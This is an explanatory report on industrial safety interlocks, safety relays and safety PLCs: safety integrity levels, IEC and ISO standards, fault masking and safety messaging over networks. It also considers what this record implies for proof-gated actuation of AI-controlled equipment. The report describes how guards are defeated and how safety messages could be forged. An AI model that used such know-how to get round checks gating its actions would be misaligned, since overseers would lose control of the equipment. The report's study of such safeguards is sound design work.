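# Certified safety interlocks and safety controllers in industrial machinery, and what their record implies for proof-gated AI actuation

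## What safety interlocks and safety controllers do

A safety interlock is a device or control logic that prevents a machine from acting unless stated conditions hold. A safety controller is a computer that runs such logic and checks itself for faults. Factories, chemical plants and railways use both to let equipment run only while it is safe, and otherwise to bring it to a condition in which it cannot hurt anyone. Engineers call this field functional safety.

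In a simple case, a metal-forming press drives a heavy ram down onto a workpiece that an operator has placed by hand, and a movable guard separates the operator from the ram. While the guard is closed, a switch on it sends a signal to a safety relay or safety controller, which keeps the ram's power contacts closed only while the signal is present. As soon as the guard leaves its closed position, the signal stops, the contacts open and the ram loses its drive. Neither the start button nor a close command from the production program then has any effect, because the ram has no power. *Safe interventions*, published by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the general principle that operators and dangerous moving parts should stay apart until the equipment is in a safe condition.

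The switch, the relay and the contacts follow a pattern common throughout the field. A sensor measures something, logic compares the measurement with a fixed condition, and a final element (a contact, a valve, a brake) acts on the equipment. IBM's *What is a Safety Instrumented System (SIS)?* describes a chemical plant where sensors measure conditions inside a reactor and the logic shuts valves to stop more material from flowing in. The process industry calls the whole chain, from sensor to valve, a safety instrumented system. HSE treats everything the chain needs to work, including the electricity supply and the compressed air that moves the valves, as part of the safety system.

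### Safety functions, safe states and demands

A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a defined hazard condition arises. In the safe state, the hazard cannot cause harm. For a press, the safe state is a stationary ram without power, and one safety function is to remove power from the ram when the guard is open.

Some processes do not have such a convenient safe state. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting the power or isolating a section of plant, from active ones. A chemical reaction that generates its own heat continues after the power is cut, so the safety system may have to inject an inhibitor or start emergency cooling. Safety then depends on pumps and their power supply, and one power cut can disable several pumps at once.

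A demand is an occasion when the safety function is needed. A press guard may face hundreds of demands in a shift, one each time the operator reaches in for the finished part, while a high-pressure shutdown on a reactor may go years without one. HSE classes a system as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year, and as high-demand or continuous if it has to act more often.

A safety function can fail to act when it is needed. The Society of Operations Engineers (SOE) relays a case in which an engineer entered a machine through its interlocked gate and the machine restarted because the interlock had failed. A safety function also fails if it acts too late, since a ram that stops just after the hand arrives does not protect the operator. HSE therefore asks for timely performance as well as readiness.

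The opposite error is a spurious trip, a shutdown when there was no hazard. It usually leaves the equipment in its safe state, but it interrupts production, and frequent trips give staff a reason to disable the device. Making a system quicker to shut down often causes more spurious trips.

HSE also distinguishes trips from interlocks in the narrow sense. A trip responds to a developing hazard, such as pressure above its limit, and should normally stay tripped until somebody resets it. An interlock blocks an action that might start a hazard, whether commanded by a person or the control system, and releases automatically once its required condition is met again.

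### Why engineers keep safety apart from ordinary control

Every press and reactor also has an ordinary control system, which keeps the machine cycling or the temperature steady. Writing the safety rules into the same program would be cheaper, but a fault in ordinary control can create a hazard and also disable any protection that shares the faulty part. For example, if a temperature sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller adds heat, and a high-temperature shutdown that relies on the same sensor never triggers.

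HSE therefore asks that protective systems be sufficiently independent of the control system and of one another. Two systems may share a power supply, a cable route or a maintenance team, but the designers then have to define how they achieve independence and account for failures that could affect both. Separation also protects safety rules from accidental changes, which can happen when a rule is part of a production program that is often modified.

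HSE also separates ordinary control systems from safety systems by limiting the reliability a designer may claim for ordinary control. The claimed failure rate can be no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years of continuous running. To claim a lower rate, a designer must treat the control system as a safety system and do all the work that entails. The limit stops people from arguing that ordinary control is so reliable that the protection behind it hardly matters.

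Process plants use several layers of protection. A chart in Honeywell's training slides, *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), shows what happens as a process value rises above its normal range. First an alarm prompts the operator to act, then the safety instrumented system shuts the process down, and then a mechanical device acts. The chart shows an explosion if the value rises beyond the last layer.

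### Required risk reduction and safety integrity levels

How dependable a safety function has to be depends on how often the hazard would arise without it and how often people are prepared to let it cause harm. Take a reactor (the numbers here are invented) whose ordinary control system fails dangerously about once in ten years, so that the demand frequency is 0.1 a year. Suppose the company has decided that it can tolerate a rupture no more than once in 50,000 years, or 0.00002 a year. The safety function must close the gap:

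largest acceptable probability of failure on demand = 0.00002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0002

The function may fail on at most one demand in 5,000, so the required risk reduction factor is 5,000. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over the life of the system.

Other layers of protection can reduce the demands on the automatic shutdown. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care might achieve. If a separate alarm and a trained operator deal with nine excursions in ten, only 0.01 demands a year reach the automatic shutdown, and its acceptable PFD rises to 0.002. This works only if the alarm does not share the failed sensor. The calculation also depends on accurate inputs. If the control system actually fails every year, the shutdown has to be ten times as dependable as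 the designers thought.

Engineers sort these targets into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |
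| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years |

A value exactly on a boundary belongs to the less strict band, so a PFD of exactly 0.01 is SIL 1, as the inequality signs in a manual from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs show. The reactor shutdown above needs SIL 3 on its own and SIL 2 with the alarm.

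The two modes need different measures because they differ in how soon a demand follows a hidden failure. A failed shutdown valve on a reactor may do no harm for years, so the relevant measure is the probability that the valve has failed when a demand occurs. On a press, the next demand is seconds away, so almost any dangerous failure will coincide with one, and the rate of dangerous failures is close to the rate of hazardous events.

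Machine builders often use a parallel scale of Performance Levels, which runs from PL a to PL e, the strictest. It is also based on dangerous failures per hour. PL e covers the same range as SIL 3, and no Performance Level corresponds to SIL 4.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function. Suppliers quote SILs for individual controllers and valves, but HSE warns that the level of the whole function still needs to be confirmed. For example, a shutdown function that combines a SIL 3 controller with a poor valve can easily end up at only SIL 1.

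A rate of one failure in several thousand years is too low to verify by watching a machine, so it is calculated, and the calculation covers only random hardware failures. Errors in specification, design or software cause systematic failures, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main standard in the field, concedes that their probability cannot in general be quantified. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a new edition, nevertheless lets a designer claim the target failure rate for a safety function once the design meets all the requirements of the standard. A safety integrity level (SIL) therefore rests partly on calculation and partly on a claim that people followed a prescribed way of working.

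IEC also limits how reliable anyone may claim a single safety system to be. The lowest targets it permits are a PFD of 10⁻⁵ and a rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. IEC describes these limits as a judgement about what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can currently achieve, and says simple designs may do better.

### The standards and their editions

The levels come from IEC 61508, a general standard that committees have adapted for particular industries. Some of the standards below belong to that family, and others were developed in parallel.

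| Standard | Field | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | All industries | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, from hazard analysis to decommissioning |
| IEC 61511 | Process plants | Safety instrumented systems |
| IEC 62061 | Machinery | Safety-related control systems, rated by SIL |
| ISO 13849 | Machinery | Safety-related parts of control systems, rated by Performance Level |
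| ISO 14119 | Machinery | Interlocking devices on guards |
| EN 50126 | Railways | Reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over the life of a system |
| EN 50128, replaced by EN 50716 in 2023 | Railways | Software |
| EN 50129 | Railways | Safety of electronic signalling systems |

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010), is still in force, and its replacement has been slow to arrive. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) told a mailing list of system-safety specialists that a first committee draft was out and that parts of it would make some people very unhappy. The IEC circulated the draft for vote on 14 February 2025 and closed that vote in May. The IEC's entry for part 1 lists the third edition as still in development, with the final round of voting closing on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association,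 an industry group that nominates members to the British committee, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Its forecast deserves some caution because it also dates the 2025 draft a year too late, but a vote that ends in November is consistent with publication in early 2027.

The planned software changes listed in IEC (2026) include clearer requirements on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying programs, and new requirements for programming tools. The 2025 draft also sorts artificial-intelligence software into three classes, according to how far engineers can assure it by known methods. The standard applies to class I as it stands, and to class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III, for which known methods do not suffice, falls outside the software scope, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware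 that runs it. The draft also requires analysts to consider malevolent actions when they study hazards, but leaves detailed countermeasures to security standards.

The requirements in part 1 of IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, date from 2016, and IEC (2017) issued a nine-page amendment the following year. The "IEC 61511:2026" that IEC (2026) put on sale in February is a discounted bundle of existing parts, the most recent of which is a technical report from 2020. IEC did revise the machinery standard, IEC 62061, and in March published a version that incorporates a second amendment (IEC, 2026). That standard deals mainly with high or continuous demand and excludes the design of complex programmable subsystems.

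### The link to proof-gated actuation

Proof-gated actuation is a proposed design for AI systems that control physical equipment, in which an actuator carries out a command from the AI only if a separate checker accepts a formal proof (a mathematical derivation that a machine can verify step by step) that the command meets a written safety specification. Safety interlocks are the nearest industrial precedent because they put a small, separate device between a capable controller and the machinery, and withhold motion by default. The designer of a press guard need not trust the production program, since no command from it can move the ram while the guard is open. Both designs depend on someone specifying the right conditions and on the hardware responding to the decision. But a guard switch detects the guard's current position, while a proof about a command concerns what will happen next in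 a mathematical model of the machine. Refusing a command is also safe only if the equipment is safe without it. On a reactor that needs emergency cooling, the hazard would grow if a checker rejected the command to start the pumps or took too long to check the proof.

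## Guard switches, safety relays and the removal of power

An industrial robot in a fenced cell depends on the same chain of switch, relay and contacts as the press. But people can walk inside the fence, so the chain has to stop the robot when someone enters and keep it still until everyone has left. A simple cell has one gate with two switches, a safety relay in the control cabinet, and two contactors, which are heavy-duty relays that connect the robot's motors to their power supply.

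### From closed gate to motion and back

While the gate is closed, each switch keeps a contact closed, and current flows from the safety relay through that contact and back, forming one of the two channels. Both channels must carry current before the relay energises the contactors. The contactors are in series in the motor supply, so both must close before the robot can move.

When a worker opens the gate, both loops break, the relay cuts the current to the contactor coils, and springs push the contactors open. The robot still loses power if one switch or one contactor fails.

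The safety relay also compares the channels. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, the usual rule is that the machine must stop if either channel switches off, and may restart only after the controller has detected both channels off and then both on again. If the contact in channel 1 sticks, channel 2 still stops the robot the next time someone opens the gate, but channel 1 never switches off, so the relay blocks the restart until someone repairs the switch.

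Closing the gate doesn't restart the robot. A worker has to press a separate reset button and then give a start command. Designers put the button outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell and nobody inside can reach it. Many relays reset only when the worker releases the button, so a jammed button can't keep resetting the system.

This still relies on the person at the button noticing a colleague crouched behind the robot. Pilz's *New edition of ISO 14119 describes the state of the art* (2025) reports that the guard-interlock standard now specifies how to safeguard gates that people can walk through. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), also defines a "personnel key", which a worker takes out of the interlock and keeps while inside to prevent an unexpected start.

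### Why most faults stop the robot

The robot can move only while current flows through the circuit. A broken wire, a loose terminal, a blown fuse or a dead power supply interrupts the current and stops the robot, just as opening the gate does.

A short circuit can keep the current flowing while the gate is open, for example if a forklift crushes the cable and two wires touch. Designers can give the two channels opposite polarity, so that a short between them overloads the supply and cuts it off. Alternatively, the relay can send test pulses down each channel and check for pulses on the wrong wire.

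The switch could also stick, because electrical contacts sometimes weld together and the spring that should separate them may be too weak or may break. ISO therefore defines "direct opening action", in which the movement of the switch's actuator separates the contacts through rigid parts, without depending on a spring, so that the worker's pull on the gate breaks the weld.

On a hinged gate, a cam typically presses the direct-opening switch as the gate opens, so if somebody removes the gate, nothing presses the switch and it continues to signal "closed". To detect a missing gate, designers can add a second switch that the closed gate holds down and a spring opens. The direct-opening switch is still needed because the cam can force it open even if a contact has welded or a spring has broken.

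Contactors can weld too, because they switch large currents. If one welds, the other still cuts the power, but the cell now has no backup and the robot behaves as before. Each contactor therefore has a monitoring contact, which is closed when the main contacts are open. A rigid mechanical link joins the two sets, so the monitoring contact can't close while a main contact is welded shut. The installer wires the monitoring contacts of both contactors into the reset circuit. After a weld, the robot still stops at the next stop command, but the reset then fails because the welded contactor's monitoring contact stays open.

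### Safe torque off and the stop categories

Many modern drives can stop a motor without contactors. A frequency inverter feeds the motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise pattern, which creates the rotating magnetic field that turns the shaft. Safe torque off (STO) blocks the switching pulses. The inverter may still be connected to the mains, but without the pattern it can't make the motor turn continuously. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* describes an arrangement in which an external safety relay or safety controller triggers STO by switching off a dedicated 24-volt supply, so here too the loss of a signal removes the torque.

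Schneider Electric's *Definitions* says that STO costs less and responds faster than external contactors. It also cautions that STO is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor, because a motor already turning coasts to rest. STO does not make the wiring safe to touch, so an electrician working on the motor still has to isolate the supply.

Engineers distinguish three stop categories, and Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches each to a drive function:

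- Category 0 corresponds to STO. The drive loses power at once and coasts, or mechanical brakes stop it.
- Category 1 corresponds to safe stop 1 (SS1). The drive brakes the motor under power and then removes the power.
- Category 2 corresponds to safe stop 2 (SS2). The drive brakes the motor and then holds it in position under power, while a monitoring function checks that it doesn't move.

A motor without a brake usually stops sooner in category 1 than in category 0, because the drive slows it instead of letting it coast. But an industrial robot has spring-applied brakes that engage as soon as the power is cut, so a category 1 stop can take longer and carry the robot further. In the simplest version of SS1, the ordinary control system slows the motor, and a delayed relay contact triggers STO after a fixed time. If the control system fails to slow the motor, the robot keeps moving until the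 delay ends and its mechanical brakes engage. The designer has to allow for that longer stop when deciding how far to place the fence from the robot.

Removing power does not always make a machine safe. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019) assumes in its example circuits that the machine is safe once its drives have no energy, and deals separately with loads that gravity can pull down. A robot arm, for example, would sag without power if its brakes did not hold it in place. The paper also notes that workers often need the machine to move while they set it up or clear a fault. The drive may then have to enforce a safely limited speed while the ordinary guard protection is off.

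### Types of interlocking device and guard locking

ISO classifies guard interlocks by how the guard operates the switch and whether the actuator is coded. The actuator is the part that transmits the guard's position to the switch, and a coded actuator has a shape or signal made for a particular switch.

| Type | How it works | Coded actuator? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical contact | No | Hinge switch or cam-operated switch |
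| 2 | Mechanical contact | Yes | Shaped metal tongue that enters a slot |
| 3 | No contact | No | Proximity switch |
| 4 | No contact | Yes | Switch that reads a radio-frequency (RFID) tag |
| 5 | Transfer of a trapped key | Not classified this way | Key that starts the machine or opens the gate, but not both at once |

Coding makes a switch harder to defeat. Low-level coding has 1 to 9 variants, medium-level 10 to 1,000, and high-level more than 1,000. With low-level coding, a spare tongue from the stores may well fit, and a worker can leave it in the switch while the gate stands open. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports that Type 2 switches play a main part in such tampering. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* includes guards that slow the job or block the view among workers' incentives to tamper. A spare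 won't work with an RFID switch that accepts only its own tag, but someone can still unscrew that tag from the gate and fix it to the switch.

An ordinary interlock is not enough for a machine that takes too long to stop. Suppose a saw blade takes ten seconds to stop and is two metres from the gate. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would reach it in 1.25 seconds. Such a machine needs guard locking, which keeps the gate shut until the danger has passed. A worker requests entry, the control stops the blade, and the lock releases after a fixed time or once a sensor detects that the blade has stopped.

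Guard locks must handle loss of power differently. A lock that opened in a power cut would let people in while a blade was still spinning, so in a common design a spring holds the bolt in place and current withdraws it. Because this could trap someone inside the cell, ISO also covers an escape release that they can operate from within.

The 2024 edition added Type 5 by incorporating a separate specification on trapped keys. It also set out test procedures for guard locks and turned an earlier technical report on fault masking into a normative annex, which is part of the standard's requirements. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), Europe adopted the text unchanged as EN ISO 14119:2025, which replaced the version based on the 2013 edition, and published an amendment in June 2026.

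### How one gate can hide a fault in another

Builders often wire all the gate switches in a robot cell in series, which uses less cable and fewer safety inputs than giving each gate its own pair of inputs. Opening any gate then breaks both channels and stops the robot. However, the safety relay detects only the combined state of each channel, so it can't identify which gate changed it.

Fault masking occurs when operating a healthy device clears the indication of a fault elsewhere or prevents that fault from being detected. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), a reprint of the ISO technical report, describes several forms. In the sequence below, gates A and B share two channels, and gate B's contact in channel 1 has stuck closed.

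| Event | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker opens gate B | Current flows | No current | Robot stops, relay registers a fault |
| Worker closes gate B | Current flows | Current flows | Relay blocks the reset |
| Worker opens gate A | No current | No current | Both channels have now switched off |
| Worker closes gate A | Current flows | Current flows | Relay allows a reset, though gate B is still faulty |
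| Lever breaks on gate B's other switch | Current flows | Current flows | Relay detects nothing |
| Worker opens gate B | Current flows | Current flows | Robot keeps running |

This sequence can occur without any tampering. A worker whose reset fails may reasonably open and close the other gates to look for the cause, and that clears the fault. The relay may also never detect the fault at all. If gate A is already open when someone opens gate B, both channels are already off, so the stuck contact affects neither, and the relay detects no mismatch as long as gate B closes before gate A. A short circuit in the cable can be hidden in the same way.

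The robot becomes dangerous only after a second fault, but the first can remain undetected indefinitely. According to the trade article *Fault masking*, this is compatible with Category 3 of the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, a category of control-system design that allows undetected faults to accumulate until the safety function is lost.

The standards therefore limit how much fault detection a designer may claim. They measure it as diagnostic coverage, the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. ISO 13849-1 classes coverage below 60 per cent as none, 60 to 90 per cent as low, and 90 to 99 per cent as medium. *Fault masking* gives coverage of up to 99 per cent for a single pair of switches on its own safety relay. For switches in series, the Bureau of Indian Standards caps the coverage at medium and the whole function at Performance Level d.

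The cap on coverage falls further as overlapping gate openings become more likely. In the simplified method, two to four rarely used gates can still reach medium coverage, five to thirty can reach only low, and more than thirty get none. Two gates that are each opened more than once an hour also get none. If several people could open different gates, the designer has to count one more gate as frequently used. If several gates will foreseeably be open at once during normal operation or servicing, the coverage is none regardless of the number of gates.

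In one worked example, a robot cell has two doors that are opened about ten times a year, with more than one operator present, and the series circuit reaches medium diagnostic coverage. In another, a single operator on a larger production line uses one door about ten times a day and the others only rarely. Coverage there is low with ordinary steady signals. In a similar line with more than one operator, there is no coverage and the achievable Performance Level drops to c. The switches could be equally reliable in both lines, because the difference comes from how people use the doors.

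Wiring each gate to its own safety inputs removes the problem, because opening gate A then can't change the signals from gate B, and gate B's fault stays on record until someone repairs it. Builders can also keep the series circuit and wire an extra contact from each switch to a separate monitoring device. Or they can use switches with internal diagnostics and monitored outputs, as many RFID switches have. Each switch turns off its own safety outputs if it finds a fault, and it can report over a data link which gate needs attention. Builders can chain these switches because fault detection no longer depends on comparing two shared wires at the end of the chain.

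### What hardwired logic can express

The wiring of a two-gate cell amounts to a short rule:

motion permitted = gate A closed AND gate B closed AND emergency stop not pressed AND reset completed

Contacts in series give AND, and contacts in parallel give OR. A relay that keeps its own coil energised acts as a simple memory, so the system retains a completed reset until the next stop. A time-delay relay can postpone the removal of power, as in SS1. With a handful of such parts, a designer can express conditions on a few on/off signals.

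Such a circuit is easy to inspect because the whole rule fits on one drawing, and an engineer can work out, part by part, what happens if each contact sticks or each wire breaks. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives many example circuits, detailed down to individual components, for Performance Levels a to e. Testing is also manageable when there are few inputs. Five on-off inputs have 32 combinations, which a technician can try in an afternoon, whereas thirty inputs have more than a billion. Changing the rule also requires moving a wire, so a later inspector can check for changes by comparing the cabinet with the drawing.

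The same simplicity rules out many useful conditions. A few relays can't calculate a robot's stopping distance from its speed and load, or slow it gradually as a person approaches. Each added gate or operating mode needs more contacts and cable, so larger installations use programmable safety controllers. Even in a small circuit, testing all 32 combinations on working equipment would not reveal fault masking, which occurs only when a contact has failed and the gates are opened in a particular order. The inspector therefore has to check the rule and also trace faults through sequences of events.

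## Safety PLCs and safety instrumented systems

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs the same program many times a second. On each pass, it reads its inputs, calculates its outputs and sets them. A safety PLC runs safety functions in the same way and also checks itself for faults.

The controller needs the self-checks because electronics can fail into either a safe or an unsafe state. A spring opens a relay when the current stops, but a transistor can fail in the conducting state, and one flipped bit in memory can turn "gate open" into "gate closed". The controller therefore has to find the fault itself and switch its outputs off.

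### One cycle of a safety PLC

In a typical two-processor design, one cycle for the robot cell runs as follows:

1. Two input circuits read the gate switches separately.
2. Two processors run the safety program, each on its own copy of the readings.
3. The processors exchange their results and compare them.
4. If the results agree and permit motion, each processor turns on one of two transistors in series. Current reaches the contactor coils only through both.
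5. The controller measures the voltage at the output and compares it with the value it commanded.
6. The processors reset a watchdog, a separate timer that cuts the power to the outputs if the next reset comes late.

A processor that hangs with its outputs on can't run any of the other checks, so the watchdog handles this case. In an example from Siemens' *Programming Guideline Safety for SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2023), the safety program takes 5 milliseconds and runs every 10, 20 or 30 milliseconds. If the program takes longer than its cycle time, the controller stops. A shorter cycle makes the safety functions respond faster but leaves less time for the ordinary production program, which runs on the same processor.

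Sharing a processor seems to conflict with the separation that HSE asks for. Siemens' *Safety Engineering in SIMATIC S7* (2013), a manual for an older product line, presents sharing as a saving because only the safety program must pass an acceptance test and engineers can change the rest while the plant runs. The separation then depends on software. Siemens (2024) describes verification blocks that the programming tool adds to the safety program. These blocks run in the background, and users can't edit them.

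Other manufacturers duplicate more of the hardware. For SIL 3, Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix Functional Safety* specifies a primary controller and a "safety partner", either of which can call for the safe state.

*The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes a railway controller that also guards against faulty compilers, the tools that translate a program into machine instructions. Developers write one mathematical model of the program and prove that the model meets its specification. Two different toolchains then each turn the model into an executable program. The controller has two processors, each of which runs both programs in every cycle, and the outputs switch off if the results differ. The design therefore tolerates compiler errors unless both compilers make the same one. It can't detect an error in the specification, because all four calculations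 then give the same wrong answer.

The processors in this controller are ordinary commercial chips, with an assumed failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. SIL 4 allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. If every chip failure were dangerous, the checks would have to catch more than 999 in 1,000.

### Checking a calculation with encoded numbers

A controller can also check its arithmetic without a second processor. One method, the AN code, multiplies every number by a constant A before the program uses it. Every valid number is then a multiple of A, and so is the sum of any two. With A = 97, the numbers 5 and 7 become 485 and 679, and their sum is 1,164, which is 97 × 12. The controller checks the result by dividing it by 97. If one bit has flipped, the result is off by a power of two, which 97 doesn't divide, so the division leaves a remainder and the controller detects the fault.

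A larger corruption has roughly a one in A chance of producing another multiple of A, so designers choose a much larger constant. The program could also fetch the wrong variable, whose value would be a valid multiple too. *A Brief Survey of Non-Residue Based Computational Error Correction* (2016) describes two extensions that deal with this. The first gives each variable its own signature B, so that the program stores A × n + B, and a compiler can work out beforehand which signature each sum should have. The second adds a timestamp to the code, which exposes a value left over from an earlier cycle.

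Conditional branches are harder to protect than arithmetic. *Securing Conditional Branches in the Presence of Fault Attacks* (2018) points out that a conditional branch remains a single point of failure under AN codes alone. The instruction "if the pressure is above the limit, close the valve" ends in one jump to another part of the program, and a fault at that moment can make the processor take the wrong branch even though every number is correct. A proof checker in front of an actuator would have the same weak point, since its work ends in one decision to accept or reject.

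### Self-tests and the response to a fault

A safety output may stay on for months, and a transistor that has failed in the conducting state then looks the same as a healthy one. The controller therefore switches each transistor off briefly, often for a millisecond or less, and checks that the voltage drops. The contactor reacts too slowly to release in that time. If the voltage stays up, the controller switches off the other transistor in series. Fast electronic devices may respond to a test pulse as if it were a stop command.

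The controller tests its working memory by writing known patterns into a few cells, reading them back and restoring the original contents. It checks the stored program by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from the whole program, and comparing it with the one recorded when the program was loaded. Both tests usually cover only a small block per cycle, so a fault may go undetected for some time.

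A safety controller tolerates a mismatch between two contacts on a gate for a set time, because they never switch at exactly the same instant. But two processors working from the same readings should always agree. If they don't, the controller can't determine which one is right, so it switches the outputs off. The CLEARSY controller then enters an endless loop that does nothing.

Siemens limits some of these shutdowns to the affected part. A fault in an input or output channel, or in the communication with it, "passivates" the channel. The program then uses zero instead of the real signal, and the rest of the plant keeps running. In one product family, a fault in the safety program itself stops the whole controller, while another family can shut down only the affected group of functions.

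An internal fault can restart the safety program with its initial values, and the controller loses its saved error information. If an unexpected start would be dangerous, the programmer has to add a lock that keeps the outputs off until somebody releases them by hand.

### Restricted programs and controlled changes

Engineers must write safety programs in restricted languages. Siemens offers two graphical languages, one of which resembles a relay circuit diagram, with fewer instructions and data types than their ordinary versions. In the CLEARSY controller, safety variables are unsigned integers, each test has a single condition, and the developer can't change the steps that read inputs and set outputs.

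These limits make the program easier to check. Because it has no open-ended loops, engineers can calculate the longest time a cycle will take, which they need to set the watchdog. A program built from a small set of instructions is also easier to translate into a second form for comparison, and a reviewer can follow the result on paper.

Much of a safety program consists of ready-made function blocks. A guard-door block, for example, compares the two switch channels and waits for the reset button. The manufacturer has an outside body assess the block once, but the assessment does not cover how engineers later connect the block to their own signals. If an engineer connects gate B's signal to the block for gate A, both processors will execute the program with that error.

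An inspector looks for changes in a safety PLC by comparing signatures instead of wiring. The programming tool calculates a signature from the whole safety program, and the inspector can check it against the one on the acceptance record. A match indicates that the program is the one people tested, though they may have tested it badly. The signature may also not cover every setting. Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix 5580 and Compact GuardLogix 5580 Controllers* (2025) lists settings that do not affect it.

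Siemens requires one password for loading a program onto the controller and another for changing the safety program. Nobody can change the safety program while it runs in safety mode, but engineers can temporarily switch that mode off to test changes on the running controller. A log records who changed or loaded the program, but Siemens forbids relying on it to detect changes. Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix Safety Concept* makes the user responsible for access control, passwords, and validating the sensors and actuators.

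### Safety messages over an untrusted network

Many plants send safety signals over the same network as ordinary production data. The network's switches, routers and radio links were not built as safety equipment, and assessing each of them would be slow and expensive. Engineers instead use the "black channel" principle, which assumes that the network may lose, delay or garble any message and puts the checks for these errors in the devices at each end.

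PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains a widely used protocol in which the safety controller and each device exchange messages continually. If the messages stop, that is a sign of trouble.

| What goes wrong | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|
| A message disappears or arrives late | No valid new message arrives before a timer runs out |
| An old message arrives again, or messages change order | The message doesn't fit the expected sequence number |
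| A message reaches the wrong device | The codename shared by sender and receiver doesn't match |
| Interference changes some bits | The checksum doesn't match the content |

PROFIsafe numbers messages with a 32-bit value because network switches can store messages and release them later. Without that delay, a single alternating bit would have been enough. The sender doesn't transmit the number. Both ends generate the same sequence from a starting value derived from the codename and include the current number when they calculate the checksum. A message from an earlier cycle therefore fails the checksum even if none of its bits have been corrupted.

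After an error, the receiver replaces the data with zeros, which normally means "stop", and a person usually has to acknowledge the fault before operation resumes. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International put the rate of dangerous failures from communication below 10⁻⁹ per hour on any network, or less than 1 per cent of what SIL 3 allows. They also report that they generated every possible case to prove mathematically that the protocol works correctly. This was feasible because the protocol is a finite-state machine.

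These measures all guard against accidents, not forgery. The checksum contains no secret key, so an intruder who knows the method, the codename and the current number can compute a valid checksum for a false message. The protocol's designers therefore require safety networks to be inside protected zones behind firewalls or encrypted links, and Siemens prohibits safety messages between controllers over public networks. Identifiers in other protocols have the same limit. OPC Foundation's *Annex B Additional information (Informative)* describes a protocol in which the receiver must know the sender's identifiers to check where data came from. This check establishes the source only if nobody has copied the identifiers.

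### An overpressure shutdown and its time budget

In a process plant, the safety PLC is the middle of a longer chain. Suppose gas flows from a high-pressure source into a vessel that can withstand 100 bar and normally runs at 60. If an outlet valve closes by mistake, the pressure rises by 2 bar per second. The safety function has to shut off the inflow before the pressure reaches 100 bar. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

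Three transmitters measure the pressure and send their readings to the safety PLC as currents between 4 and 20 milliamps. A broken wire gives zero current, which is outside that range, so the PLC detects the fault. In normal operation, a powered solenoid valve feeds compressed air to the shutdown valve in the gas line, and the air holds the shutdown valve open against a spring. When two of the three readings exceed 80 bar, the PLC cuts the current to the solenoid valve, which releases the air and lets the spring close the shutdown valve.

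The vessel's pressure takes 20 seconds to rise from 60 to 100 bar. Engineers call this interval, from the start of the upset to the dangerous event, the process safety time. The pressure takes 10 seconds to reach the trip point, which leaves 10 seconds for the whole chain to respond.

| Part of the chain | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Transmitter | 0.5 s |
| Network and safety PLC, including the wait for the next cycle | 0.3 s |
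| Solenoid valve releases the air | 0.7 s |
| Shutdown valve closes | 5.0 s |
| Allowance for one failure during the response | 0.5 s |
| **Total** | **7.0 s** |

The allowance follows a rule in the PROFIsafe description. If a part fails just as the signal passes through it, the system responds only when that part's watchdog times out. The designer calculates the extra delay for each part and adds the largest, assuming that two parts won't fail at the same moment.

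If the pressure keeps rising at the full rate until the valve has closed, it reaches 94 bar. But the margin of 3 seconds is easy to lose. If the valve grows stiff and takes 9 seconds to close, the total is 11 seconds and the pressure reaches 102 bar, although every component has done what the controller commanded. If the plant later increases the flow so that the pressure rises by 4 bar per second, only 5 seconds remain after the trip point, and even a new valve is too slow. Lowering the trip point to 70 bar would gain 5 seconds at the original flow, but it would also cause more spurious trips.

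A faster controller would hardly help, because the valve takes 5 of the 7 seconds. The valve and the transmitters also usually account for most of the probability of failure. In Siemens' worked example, the controller, its input and output modules and the communication together have 1.13 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, about 11 per cent of the SIL 3 limit.

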